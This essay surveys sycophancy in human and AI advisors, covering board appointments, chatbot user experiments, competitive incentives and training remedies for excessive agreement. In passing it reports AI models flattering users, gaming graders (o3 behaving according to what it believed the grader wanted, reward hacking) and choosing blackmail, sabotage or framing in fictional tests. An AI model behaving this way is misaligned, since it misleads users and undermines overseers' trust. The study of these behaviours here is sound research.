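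Training has no outside market either, where someone else might reward an answer that received a low score. But the developer chooses who or what scores the answers, and minority shareholders rarely have that much control over who nominates their directors.

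## Do principals choose advisors who agree with them?

Principals often choose advisors who agree with them. Companies have appointed independent directors who already held unusually favourable opinions of them, and in experiments most people prefer a chatbot that takes their side. Better incentives for advisors cannot fix this on their own, because a principal can pass over an honest advisor who would disagree and pick another honest one who shares the principal's mistake.

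### Analysts who joined the board

Researchers rarely know what directors thought of a company before they joined its board. *Hiring Cheerleaders* (Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy, 2012) avoids this problem by studying sell-side analysts who later became directors of companies they had covered. These directors met the regulatory definition of independence, but they had already published recommendations to buy, hold or sell the companies' shares.

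Of the future directors' recommendations, 82.0% were "buy" or "strong buy", compared with 56.9% of other recommendations. The future directors also performed worse than other analysts, so it is hard to argue that companies chose them for their judgement.

Suppose a board has three independent seats, and treat these percentages as the chance that each new director starts with a favourable opinion. If the board picked analysts at random, the chance that all three would be favourable is 18%. If it picked them the way companies actually did, the chance is 55%.

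The companies' choices may not explain the whole difference. An analyst who thinks poorly of a company is less likely to accept a seat on its board, and some analysts may have written favourable reports hoping to get one. Former analysts are also a small and unusual group of directors.

Westphal and Stern (2007) found that outside directors at large American companies were more likely to gain further board seats through fellow directors if they ingratiated themselves with them. Directors who monitored managers closely were less likely to gain seats this way. A chief executive who wants an agreeable director can therefore learn a candidate's reputation from other directors, without needing the kind of published opinions that analysts produce.

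### When the chief executive helps choose

*CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members* (Shivdasani and Yermack, 1999) compared companies by who picked their directors. Companies appointed fewer independent directors and more outsiders with conflicts of interest when the chief executive sat on the nominating committee or when no such committee existed. The independent directors these companies appointed were also more likely to sit on many other boards, which leaves less time for each.

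This comparison does not prove that the chief executive's involvement caused the weaker appointments, because a company with a dominant chief executive might attract less independent candidates whoever nominated them. But share prices also reacted less favourably to the appointment of a formally independent director when the chief executive had been involved. Investors lose money when directors monitor poorly, and they seem to have valued these directors less.

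Companies had begun to remove chief executives from the selection of directors by the time of the study, but that does not necessarily end their influence. Management Issues' *Keeping up appearances* describes research in which chief executives responded to criticism from analysts by pressing the nominating committee for directors who only looked independent. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Strategic Director Appointments* (2022) points to a subtler method, in which the chief executive nominates outsiders who are independent but have convenient skills and experience. A rule about business ties would not exclude an independent director who knows little about the company's weakest area.

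### China's 2023 nomination rules

In July 2023 China's securities regulator approved the first significant reform of the country's independent director system since 2001, much of which concerns who may serve. Qiu (2023), in *China's Independent Director System Faces Reforms*, reports that independent directors now need more than five years of relevant work experience and may sit on at most three domestic listed boards, down from five. About 20% of independent directors had held four or more seats.

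The tighter cap could weaken directors' incentive to please insiders at other companies, because a director with three seats cannot take a fourth. In Levit and Malenko's theory, weakening that incentive would help where insiders control appointments but do harm where shareholders control them.

The reform also bars people from nominating anyone whose close ties to them could compromise the nominee's independence. Investor-protection bodies, such as the centre that bought 100 shares in each listed company, may publicly ask shareholders for permission to nominate independent directors on their behalf. A company electing two or more independent directors must use cumulative voting, in which each share carries one vote per seat and a shareholder may give all of these votes to one candidate.

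Suppose an owner holds 34% of the shares, three board seats are open, and the only other shareholders who vote hold 20%. The owner then has 63% of the shares voted (34 / 54) and would win all three seats under ordinary voting. Under cumulative voting, any group with more than a quarter of the shares voted can win one of the three seats, so the other shareholders, with 37%, can elect one director if they agree on a candidate.

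That director would still be heavily outnumbered, and Qiu reports that controlling shareholders keep significant influence over nominations. Minority shareholders gain little from cumulative voting if the controlling shareholder nominates every candidate.

### Trust in a chatbot that takes the user's side

A user can choose a new AI advisor in seconds. Cheng and colleagues studied how an advisor's agreement affects that choice in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit readers had judged to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of that person's behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed their own conflicts in a live chat.

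The table gives the estimated effect of receiving approval instead of disapproval, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Participant's rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Would use the advisor again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

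In the live chat, the chatbot's approval made participants about 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% of participants whose chatbot had disapproved apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those whose chatbot had approved. Participants trusted the approving chatbot 8–9% more and said they were 13% more likely to use it again.

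The second experiment also varied whether participants believed the reply came from a person or an AI system. They trusted the supposed AI less and rated its reply lower, but its approval affected their opinion of their own conduct just as much. Labeling advice as AI-generated would therefore do little to protect users.

These experiments compare a yes-man with a contrarian, not with an honest advisor. The disapproving chatbot in the live chat had instructions to oppose every user. Some participants had presumably behaved well in their conflicts, so they had good reason not to return to a chatbot that condemned them anyway. The results show that people prefer approval to condemnation, but they don't establish whether people also prefer approval to a fair assessment.

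### Choosing between chatbots

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people discussed a personal situation with three versions of GPT-4o, for three turns each. One version affirmed the user's views, one gave several perspectives without taking a side, and one questioned the user's reasoning. Participants did not know which was which, and then chose the one they most wanted to continue with.

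People chose the affirming version 54.6% of the time. They chose the other two 25% and 20% of the time, figures calculated from the study's reported test statistic. People who chose the affirming version tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging version more often said that it gave the most objective advice.

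Many in the majority may therefore have wanted something other than advice, rather than mistaking agreement for good advice. However, when Ibrahim and colleagues asked a separate group what they wanted from an AI system in such situations, people valued emotional support and validation from it much less than from friends and family. What people say they want from a chatbot can differ from what they choose after trying one.

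Affirming AI systems remained appealing with longer use. In a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, those who talked to an AI system had up to 12 conversations about questionable choices, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. Participants with the affirming version felt increasingly understood, even though it had no memory of earlier conversations. Compared with the other groups, they also found their conversations more helpful and were more willing to act on the advice.

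Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, describes a related experiment by Hall and Hart, published in *Computers in Human Behavior*. In it, 438 people each discussed a relationship problem with a validating chatbot, a challenging one or a popular model with no special instructions. People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth.

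People can feel they have learned something when they haven't, and they may write more only because they have to defend themselves. The third group's results are more informative about the market. Its ordinary chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one, so a user who never picks a style may get agreement by default.

### Why users may not notice the difference

People can only choose a more accurate advisor if they can recognise one. In experiments that Cheng and colleagues described in a preprint, participants often called the approving chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest", and such descriptions were about as common for the disapproving one. A user looking for an impartial advisor could therefore pick a flatterer by mistake.

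People can even rate an advisor more highly when it argues for something false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. Those who heard the case for the theory rated the model as more informative and collaborative, and trusted AI more afterwards. Because the participants had no firm opinion, a preference for advisors who agree with them cannot easily explain the result.

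Users may also leave an advisor that gives them better evidence. In the number-sequence experiment by Batista and Griffiths, people who saw random examples were the most likely to discover the rule. They were also the most likely to drop out, with 16.1% never giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose chatbot chose examples to confirm their guess. The random examples may have been confusing rather than unwelcome, but a developer who measured only how many users stayed would have picked the worse advisor.

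People show a similar preference on political topics. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje and colleagues) covers three experiments with 3,285 people and four language models. According to Batista and Griffiths, participants rated sycophantic replies higher in quality and were more willing to use sycophantic chatbots again, although these chatbots had made their attitudes more extreme.

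Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* reports that people in a study by CIP wanted chatbots to challenge and correct them more. This is weak evidence of what those people would use, because Ibrahim and colleagues found a gap between what people say they want and what they choose.

*Investigating perceived trust and utility of balanced news chatbots* (Dubey, Ketelaar et al., 2026) studies chatbots that present several viewpoints on the news. *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust* (Dolan, 2026) reports that even people with strong conspiracy beliefs tended to respond well to them. People probably find it easier to accept several views of a news story than criticism of their own conduct.

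### Must competition favour flattery?

Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy because it attracts users, and that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem. This does not mean that every developer must flatter users to compete.

In the choice experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 45.4% of participants preferred one of the two less agreeable versions. Suppose all of these participants would use any less agreeable chatbot available, everyone else would use a flattering one, and developers offering the same style of chatbot would split its users equally.

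| Developers in the market | Each one's share if all flatter | Share for one that stops flattering |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 45% |
| 3 | 33% | 45% |
| 5 | 20% | 45% |

Two developers both do better by flattering, but when there are three or more, one gains by offering something franker. The actual gain would be smaller if some of the 45.4% cared too little about style to switch, but the example shows that a frank competitor can have room even when most people prefer flattery.

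Making a chatbot franker also takes little effort. Lee cites a Georgia Tech simulation in which a single instruction not to simply agree reduced replies that endorsed delusions by 73.8%. Developers sometimes act against flattery even while competing for users. Anthropic reported less sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5 than in its predecessor, and OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update after complaints, although users can complain only about flattery they notice.

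Competition between advisors doesn't correct users who like approval. They keep a flattering advisor, and they may be the ones who most need an objection. TechRadar's *I find it sycophantic but it gives me dopamine hits* mentions people who changed their chatbot's settings to avoid flattery and others who stopped using AI altogether because of it. If enough people who dislike flattery leave, the ratings come increasingly from users who enjoy being agreed with, which can distort what developers learn.

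### When the buyer pays for mistakes

A user who enjoys agreement may still prefer a frank advisor if mistakes are expensive enough and the user notices them. In simplified form, the user chooses the frank advisor when

n × S > E

Here S is the average amount the frank advisor saves per decision, n is the share of that saving the user notices and credits to the advisor, and E is how much the user values the pleasure of agreement.

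Compared with the yes-man in the earlier example, the careful advisor prevents 18 bad decisions out of 100 and blocks eight good ones. If a bad decision costs 1,000 yuan and missing a good one costs 500, the careful advisor saves 18,000 − 4,000 = 14,000 yuan, or 140 per decision. A user who values agreement at 20 yuan per decision will choose the careful advisor once they notice just over 14% of this saving. If the stakes are a tenth as large, the saving is only 14 yuan per decision, and the user will prefer the yes-man even if they notice all of it.

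Track records help only people who make enough decisions. Someone who makes five big decisions, each with a 20% chance of being wrong, has a 33% chance of getting all five right, and an advisor who always agreed would then have a perfect record. A company that makes 500 such decisions can expect about 100 to be wrong. That is enough to distinguish this advisor from one who dissents when the company is wrong, if the company records how its decisions turn out.

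The evidence that real buyers behave this way is indirect and comes mostly from corporate boards. Investors valued independent directors less when the chief executive had helped choose them, and a reputation for siding with shareholders helps directors win seats in countries where shareholders are strong. The chatbot experiments by Cheng and colleagues and by Ibrahim and colleagues cannot settle the question, because they asked about personal problems and did not show participants how the advice had turned out.

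### Users, employers and independent bodies

| Who chooses | Pays for mistakes | Enjoys agreement | Can see results |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Yes, often much later | Yes | Rarely, with few decisions to compare |
| Employer | Mostly | Its staff and managers do | Yes, if it keeps records |
| Independent body | No | No | Yes, if it can run tests or collect records |

Users know best what they want from a conversation, and nobody else has a strong claim to decide how a friendly chat should go. Users are less able to judge advice about a rare and expensive decision, where they may not discover a mistake for years.

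An employer has more reason to want objections and more data to judge them by, but people within the company make the choice. If a manager picks the system that will assess the manager's own plans, the choice resembles a chief executive picking directors. So and Imas found that models told they reported to the chief executive favoured the chief executive's bonus, and a manager might well find a system with that kind of bias more helpful. Selecting systems by surveying staff satisfaction would also bring back the preference for agreement. A finance or audit department that answers for the losses would choose better than the manager or the surveyed staff.

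An independent body can hold every developer to the same standard, so that users cannot switch from an honest advisor to a flattering one. Cheng and colleagues propose that regulators require audits of models' behaviour before release. These audits would need to count the times a model objects wrongly as well as the times it fails to object when it should.

An outside body that chooses advisors for users is not harmed by their bad advice or pleased by their flattery, so its choice depends on whom it answers to. Chief executives found ways to influence nominating committees that were supposed to be independent of them, and developers would have similar reasons to influence an auditor. A government body might also prefer advisors that share the government's opinions, in which case users would get an advisor that agrees with the government instead of with them.

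## Which changes to training produce disagreement at the right times?

Most methods that make AI models agree less with users who are wrong also make them agree less with users who are right. Training on both cases together works better, but only for some models and some kinds of question. Nearly all the evidence comes from quizzes with known answers, not from advice on decisions such as whether to open a shop.

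Developers can change the examples a model learns from, the scores its answers earn, the character it learns or the instructions it receives. To measure false objections, researchers usually pick questions that a model gets wrong on its own. They then give the model the right answer through a user or a document and count how often it keeps its wrong answer.

### Examples in which the user's opinion is no guide to the truth

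The simplest remedy is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work by Wei and colleagues that used artificial examples in which the truth does not depend on the user's opinion. For instance, users might endorse a false sum as often as they reject it. Their opinion then carries no information about whether the sum is correct, so the model learns to ignore it.

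This training teaches a model to ignore its users' answers, which is right only if the users do no better than chance. Suppose a model answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly by itself. It should ignore users who are right 50% of the time, but it would do better to adopt the answers of users who are right 80% of the time.

Rewards can use the same idea. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which hints named the correct answer half the time. The training rewarded correct answers whether the hint was right or wrong, and the models still performed well when it was right. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the models used right hints to correct their mistakes.

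### Consistency training

Consistency training teaches a model to answer the same way with and without the user's opinion. The usual form has three steps:

1. The developer asks the model a question without any opinion and keeps the answer.
2. The developer adds an opinion, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?"
3. Training makes the model more likely to give its original answer to the new version.

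The model supplies the correct answers itself, so nobody has to write them. A second form matches the model's internal activity on the two versions instead of its words. Irpan and colleagues tested both forms on a multiple-choice general-knowledge exam in which the user always suggested a wrong answer. The table shows how often each model avoided that answer.

| Model | Before training | After matching answers | After matching internal activity |
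|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

Accuracy on the same exam without suggestions changed by no more than 2.5 points. It mattered that the training answers came from the model itself. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers from an older, weaker model, its accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%, and it adopted more of the users' wrong answers.

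This test could not count false objections because every suggestion was wrong, so Gupta and colleagues also tested right suggestions. They trained two small models with four forms of consistency training on the same data. On questions that a model got wrong by itself, it followed both right and wrong suggestions more than half the time before training. After training, it followed both much less often, and the two rates fell by about the same amount.

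Gupta and colleagues also compared how much useful and harmful agreement fell across different wordings and positions of the suggestion. In seven of the eight combinations of model and method, useful agreement fell 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as harmful agreement. In the eighth, it fell 3.6 times as much, because the training had barely reduced harmful agreement.

A model can satisfy each of these training goals perfectly by ignoring the user. Gupta and colleagues tried to avoid this by changing the answers the model learned from. In one version, they kept the model's answer when it was right and replaced it when the model was wrong and the user was right. This preserved more of the useful agreement but removed less of the harmful agreement.

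The position of the user's opinion also mattered. The training data put it before the question, and when it came at the very end of the message instead, two of the methods removed less than a tenth of the harmful agreement. A user who describes a plan and then adds "I'm sure this will work" might therefore get little protection. Varying the position during training extended the effect to opinions at the end of the message, but on one model it halved the effect for opinions at the beginning.

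Whether a model should ignore its user depends on which of them is right more often. Consider 100 questions that either the user or the model, but not both, would answer correctly alone. Suppose the model follows the user on 50 of them before training and on 10 afterwards.

| Questions on which the model knows better | Missed objections, before and after | False objections, before and after | All errors, before and after |
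|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 40, then 8 | 10, then 18 | 50, then 26 |
| 50 | 25, then 5 | 25, then 45 | 50, then 50 |
| 20 | 10, then 2 | 40, then 72 | 50, then 74 |

The first row probably describes a capable model taking a general-knowledge quiz. The last row may describe a shop owner on the subjects of the street, the suppliers and the regular customers, even if the model is better at checking the arithmetic.

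Consistency training also depends on the model already behaving well. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) found that the same methods that reduced reward hacking (cheating to get a high score) increased sycophancy in models that were already sycophantic. The paper suggests that cheating takes many narrow forms, whereas agreeing with the user is a coherent strategy that consistency training can strengthen.

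### Training on pressure and evidence together

A more direct approach is to teach a model to keep its answer under pressure and change it when it sees evidence. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, did this with four small open models. They trained each model to prefer the better answer in a pair, without using a separate reward model. One set of pairs favoured keeping a correct answer when the user objected without giving a reason, and another favoured correcting a wrong answer after reading a reference note.

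The table shows the results for one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points. Giving in to pressure should fall, and correcting mistakes should rise.

| Questions | Giving in, after pressure training only | Correcting mistakes, after pressure training only | Giving in, after joint training | Correcting mistakes, after joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
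| Facts about lesser-known subjects | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| Checking claims | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Numerical reasoning | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

Training only to resist pressure made this model far worse at using evidence to check claims. Joint training avoided that loss, but the model then gave in to pressure more often on numerical questions. Across all four models, joint training improved both abilities in nine of 16 combinations of model and question type. It did worst on Qwen3 8B, which had rarely given in before training. Even training only to resist pressure made that model give in more often on all four question types.

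The training method may matter too. Gupta and colleagues cite work by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues in which training a model only to resist persuasion made it worse at accepting useful persuasion, while training on preferences could teach it when to accept. Gupta and colleagues also cite another benchmark in which imitating the same good answers did not teach a model when to accept persuasion.

*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) used rewards to improve how models reason before they answer. In 1,000 cases where a model had been wrong, a simulated user offered the correct answer but added "I am not sure". The trained models accepted it in 65% to 80% of cases, depending on the model. The rest count as errors in this test, but a hesitant suggestion is weak evidence, and a model that always accepted one would also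 accept wrong suggestions.

Letting a model reason before it answers may help it both keep right answers and correct wrong ones. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that the trade-off between the two depends on how much the model may write before answering. When it can reason first, even a challenge that contains no information can prompt it to find its own mistake.

### Why the two kinds of agreement are hard to separate

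Sycophancy may be part of a general habit of using whatever a prompt contains. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) attached the same false claims to different sources. Models followed a user's unsupported claim more often than a neutral third party's, but they followed apparently credible sources, such as experts and reference works, far more often than they followed users. Disabling a tiny set of internal weights that supported sycophancy in open models also made those models less responsive to corrections from reliable sources.

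Ma and colleagues found a similar overlap, with many of the same internal components driving both giving in to pressure and accepting evidence. Vennemeyer and colleagues found different internal patterns for sycophantic and genuine agreement, but only on questions the model could already answer. The newer studies include cases where the model is wrong and needs to learn from someone else. A model may be able to tell true claims from false ones when it knows the answer, but have no separate mechanism for deciding whom to believe when it doesn't.

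### Penalising agreement

A developer could also subtract points whenever an answer agrees with the user. Suppose a reward model scores agreement 0.4 points higher than an objection when the user is wrong and 0.9 points higher when the user is right. Before training, the AI system agrees with 20% of wrong users and 80% of right ones. Using the same training formula as in the earlier worked example, with β again at 0.2, penalties of different sizes would give these results:

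| Penalty for agreeing | Missed objections | False objections |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 0.3% |
| 0.6 points | 8% | 5% |
| 1.2 points | 0.5% | 53% |

The moderate penalty works well because the reward model can partly distinguish users who are right from users who are wrong. The large penalty produces an advisor that disagrees even with users who are right. If the reward model couldn't distinguish the two groups at all, no penalty of this kind would help it do so.

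Fein and colleagues tried a subtler correction on real reward models. They looked for a direction in a reward model's internal activity that distinguished agreement from disagreement, and then removed it. The same technique reduced biases toward long answers and against expressions of doubt. For sycophancy, however, it could not reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right or causing other problems. The result suggests that reward models do not represent excessive agreement as a separate feature that a developer can remove, although the method was not a penalty and the researchers did not train a chatbot with the corrected scores.

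An older experiment did use a penalty. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a simple detector to recognise sycophancy from a model's internal activity and subtracted its score from the reward. Using this corrected reward to choose answers made feedback on poems depend less on whether users said they liked or disliked them. But poems have no correct verdict, so the test cannot show how often the model objects wrongly.

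*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) proposes splitting the reward into two parts. Each question comes with two opposed sets of evidence and several levels of pressure from an authority. One part of the reward favours giving the same answer with and without the pressure, and the other favours answers that follow the evidence. A model that ignored everything in the prompt would score well on the first part but badly on the second. Consistency training has no equivalent of the second part, so it does not protect against this.

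### Hiding the user's opinion from the grader

A developer could remove the user's opinion before showing the conversation to the grader, who would then judge the answer on the facts. A grader who does not know what the user believes cannot reward an answer for matching that belief, but may still make the same mistake as the user.

It also has a drawback, because people often mix opinions with facts. If an owner writes "I'm confident of these sales because I've already signed the contracts", a blind grader needs to know about the contracts but not the owner's confidence. Removing the whole sentence would make justified agreement look careless, and training would then reward a false objection.

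Telling a model that the user will not see its answer seems to do little to reduce the influence of the user's false beliefs. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad told models either that the user would see their answer or that only an independent grader would, and in both cases that only factual accuracy counted. The user's false belief shifted the answers by a similar amount either way. They tested finished models, so blind grading during training could still help.

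Another proposal is to tell the model how easily its grader can be swayed. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a model checks users' answers to one-digit sums, and a label shows how suggestible the grader is. The most suggestible grader gives the model 1.5 points for accepting a wrong answer, compared with 1 point for rejecting it. After training, the developer sets the label to "0%", hoping the model will extend the pattern to a less suggestible grader than any it has met. But the model could learn to flatter whenever it believes the grader is suggestible, as the late version of o3 kept or broke its promise depending on what it believed the grader wanted.

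### Rating advice after its consequences

Asking users to rate advice after they have seen the results could correct their first impressions. In the earlier worked example, raters preferred wrong agreement in 60% of comparisons, and training raised its rate from 20% to 65%. Suppose instead that users rate advice about a bad plan only after trying the plan, that such plans fail 70% of the time, and that users then prefer whichever answer proved right. They would prefer the warning in 70% of comparisons, and the same training would reduce wrong agreement from 20% to 0.4%. For a sound plan that succeeds 70% of the time, the same ratings would favour agreement, so this method discourages both agreeing with bad plans and warning against sound ones.

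The benefit disappears quickly if users don't connect the result with the advice. If only a third do, and the rest keep their first impression, users overall prefer wrong agreement 50% of the time (a third of 30% plus two thirds of 60%). Training would then leave wrong agreement at 20%.

Simulation lets raters compare answers without waiting for real results. A computer model predicts what would probably happen under each answer, and the rater sees those predictions before choosing. The model can also show what would have happened to a plan that the user abandoned after a warning, which real results never show. But the ratings can be no better than the simulation.

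*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) offers a reward that does not require anyone to know the truth. In this method, called the Bayesian truth serum, a model answers a question several times and each time predicts what share of the other answers will take each position. An answer earns points for being more common than predicted. If 30% of the answers warn that a plan will fail when the average prediction was 20%, a warning scores ln(0.3 / 0.2), or about 0.41, and an approval scores ln(0.7 / 0.8), or about −0.13.

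The paper proves that, under its assumptions and with enough answers, an honest answer earns more on average than one that repeats the user's view. It does not prove that training would lead to honest answers. The proof also assumes that each answer reflects its own private evidence, but repeated answers from one AI model may share the same error.

Larger rewards for honesty may not be enough either. In the theory of Xu and colleagues, a system that always agrees never receives ratings for honest answers, so having raters score honesty more highly would not change its behaviour. The developer would have to have raters score agreement poorly, make the system try honest answers or change the system's assumption. Xu and colleagues favour changing the assumption, and argue that adjusting rewards produces safe behaviour only within narrow ranges.

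### Teaching reasons and character

Anthropic has had some success with training that explains why good conduct is good. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could reach a goal by blackmail, by sabotaging research or by framing someone for a crime. It misbehaved in 22% of cases. Training on about 10,000 similar situations in which the AI behaved well reduced this only to 15%. When the training replies also explained the ethical reasons for good behaviour, the rate fell to about 3%.

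Training on 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of conversations in which the AI advised a user facing a dilemma, rather than facing one itself, matched the best result from 85 million tokens of situations like those in the test. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

Some of this advice contains the kind of disagreement a director might offer. In one example, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automated defences act with less human approval, because attacks are getting faster and an attack on another company has alarmed the board. The advisor declines to name a new limit, asks why an earlier automated response caused a blackout, and points out that the other company suffered a different kind of attack.

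Even so, the main results concern blackmail, sabotage and framing, not sycophancy. Refusing to blackmail someone is a different skill from noticing that a forecast is impossible. Training on ethical reasons might make a model more willing to mention a problem it has noticed, but there is less reason to expect the training to help it notice more problems.

Other evidence on whether such training carries over is less favourable. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement from one Anthropic team's statement of research priorities, not a measurement of sycophancy. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved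 AI did not substantially change its scores on realistic chat and agent tests.

These findings partly agree. Kutasov and colleagues also found that training directly on situations like those in the test did little to improve behaviour in other situations. The findings differ on documents about good AI behaviour. At Anthropic, the benefits of training on such documents survived later training, but the two companies used different models and documents. A developer who wanted to improve disagreement with this method would have to test the model with both mistaken users and users who are right, instead of inferring the improvement from a low rate of blackmail.

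### Changing the prompt

The simplest change users and businesses can make without retraining a model is to add an instruction to the prompt not to agree automatically. In a Georgia Tech simulation that Lee describes, replies endorsing delusions fell sharply after one such instruction, but that figure does not measure how often the model then objected to true beliefs.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad measured both effects in recent models. They paired questions that a model had answered correctly with wrong suggestions, and an equal number that it had answered wrongly with the right answers. Instructions against sycophancy made models adopt fewer suggestions from the user and also from sources described as trustworthy, though the instructions mentioned only the user. The two decreases were closely related, with a correlation of 0.87 among the commercial models (1 would be a perfect correlation).

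The models already differed in this way without instruction. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of users' suggestions, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 also adopted only 27% of suggestions from trustworthy sources, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. A test that used only mistaken users would rank Opus 5 far ahead and would not show how rarely it accepts good corrections.

Users can also leave out their opinion by asking for a neutral assessment or by turning a claim into a question. "My shop will have 200 customers a day" becomes "How many customers a day could this shop serve?" An experiment by Irpan and colleagues suggests how much this could help. They gave a small model questions that contained a wrong suggestion, then replaced its internal activity with its activity on the same questions without the suggestion. The model then avoided the wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%.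 But users would have to notice which of their beliefs to turn into questions, and a mistaken assumption is easy to overlook.

They should still keep their evidence, but present it as evidence rather than as opinion. Ma and colleagues gave models the same correcting note, presented either as a reference or as the user's opinion. Gemma 3 4B corrected 60% of its mistakes when the note was presented as a reference and 45% when it was presented as the user's opinion. The other three models showed smaller gaps in the same direction.

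### From quizzes to business advice

| Remedy | What researchers tested | Effect on false objections |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency training | Multiple-choice questions | More of them, when measured |
| Joint training on pressure and evidence | Facts, claims and numerical problems | Fewer in many cases |
| Penalty based on a sycophancy detector | Feedback on poems | Impossible to count |
| Training on ethical advice and reasons | Fictional chances to blackmail or sabotage | Not part of the main tests |
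| Instructions against sycophancy | Multiple-choice questions | More of them |

None of these experiments tested whether a model objected at the right times to a plan that would cost someone money. Kutasov and colleagues came closest by including advice on serious decisions in their training data, but they measured how the AI itself acted.

Results from quiz questions may not carry over to business plans. A quiz question has one answer to accept or reject, but a business plan contains many assumptions, most of which may be sound. The advisor has to find the flawed assumption that matters and object to it without rejecting the rest.

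### A wrong revenue assumption

Suppose someone plans to open a café and writes, "I'm sure we'll take 1.5 million yuan in the first year. Is the plan sound?" The plan assumes 200 customers a day, spending 25 yuan each, on 300 days a year. Costs will be 1.2 million yuan. But the café has 20 seats, and each seat can be used by six customers a day, so the café can serve only 120. Revenue would be 900,000 yuan, and the owner would lose 300,000.

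A second owner has the same plan but also has a takeaway counter with records of 80 sales a day. This café can serve 200 customers and earn a profit of 300,000 yuan, so the advisor should object to the first plan and approve the second.

In consistency training, the developer removes "I'm sure" and asks the model to assess the first plan. Training then teaches the model to give the confident owner the same answer, whether it warned about the limit of 120 or missed it. For the second owner, the developer must remove the confidence but keep the sales records. If an automatic filter deletes both, the model will warn that the café can serve only 120 people, and training will reinforce this false objection.

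With simulated consequences, a rater compares an answer that approves the plan with one that objects to the customer numbers. Suppose each owner opens the café after approval and gives up the idea after an objection. The simulation should show these results:

| Owner | After approval | After an objection |
|---|---|---|
| Seats only | Loses 300,000 yuan | Loses nothing |
| Seats and takeaway counter | Earns 300,000 yuan | Earns nothing |

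The rater would prefer the objection for the first owner and the approval for the second, so training would discourage both errors. But if the simulation copied the plan's figure of 200 customers, it would show a profit of 300,000 yuan for both owners, and training would reward the model for approving a café certain to lose money. If it counted only the seats, it would show a loss for both, and training would reward the model for talking the second owner out of a profitable business. The simulation therefore has to calculate customer numbers from the seats and the sales records, not from the owner's forecast.

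## Does it help to appoint a separate critic?

Appointing a critic usually makes a group examine a proposal more carefully, but people tend to take an assigned objection less seriously than one from someone who means it. A principal might still appoint a critic because it is hard to train one advisor to disagree at the right times, and principals often pick advisors who share their mistakes.

An assigned critic is often called a devil's advocate. The Catholic Church created the role in 1587 to argue against candidates for sainthood and ended its traditional form in 1983, according to Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). A devil's advocate objects because the role requires it, while an authentic dissenter thinks the proposal is wrong. Both can use the same words, so researchers can test whether sincerity matters.

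### Groups with an assigned critic

Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) compared ways for groups to make strategic decisions. In consensus groups, members exchanged ideas freely and sought a solution everyone could accept. In devil's advocacy groups, some members made a proposal and the others probed every part of it. Roberto (2001) turned these procedures into a classroom exercise, *Decision-Making Exercises (A), (B), and (C)*. He writes that devil's advocacy leads groups to evaluate assumptions more carefully, while consensus brings more commitment, satisfaction and harmony. The people who receive the most useful criticism may therefore enjoy it least, as with chatbot users.

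In *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, Schweiger and Sandberg (1989) compared each group's work with the average of its members' individual work. Devil's advocacy groups did significantly better than their members' average, but consensus groups did not.

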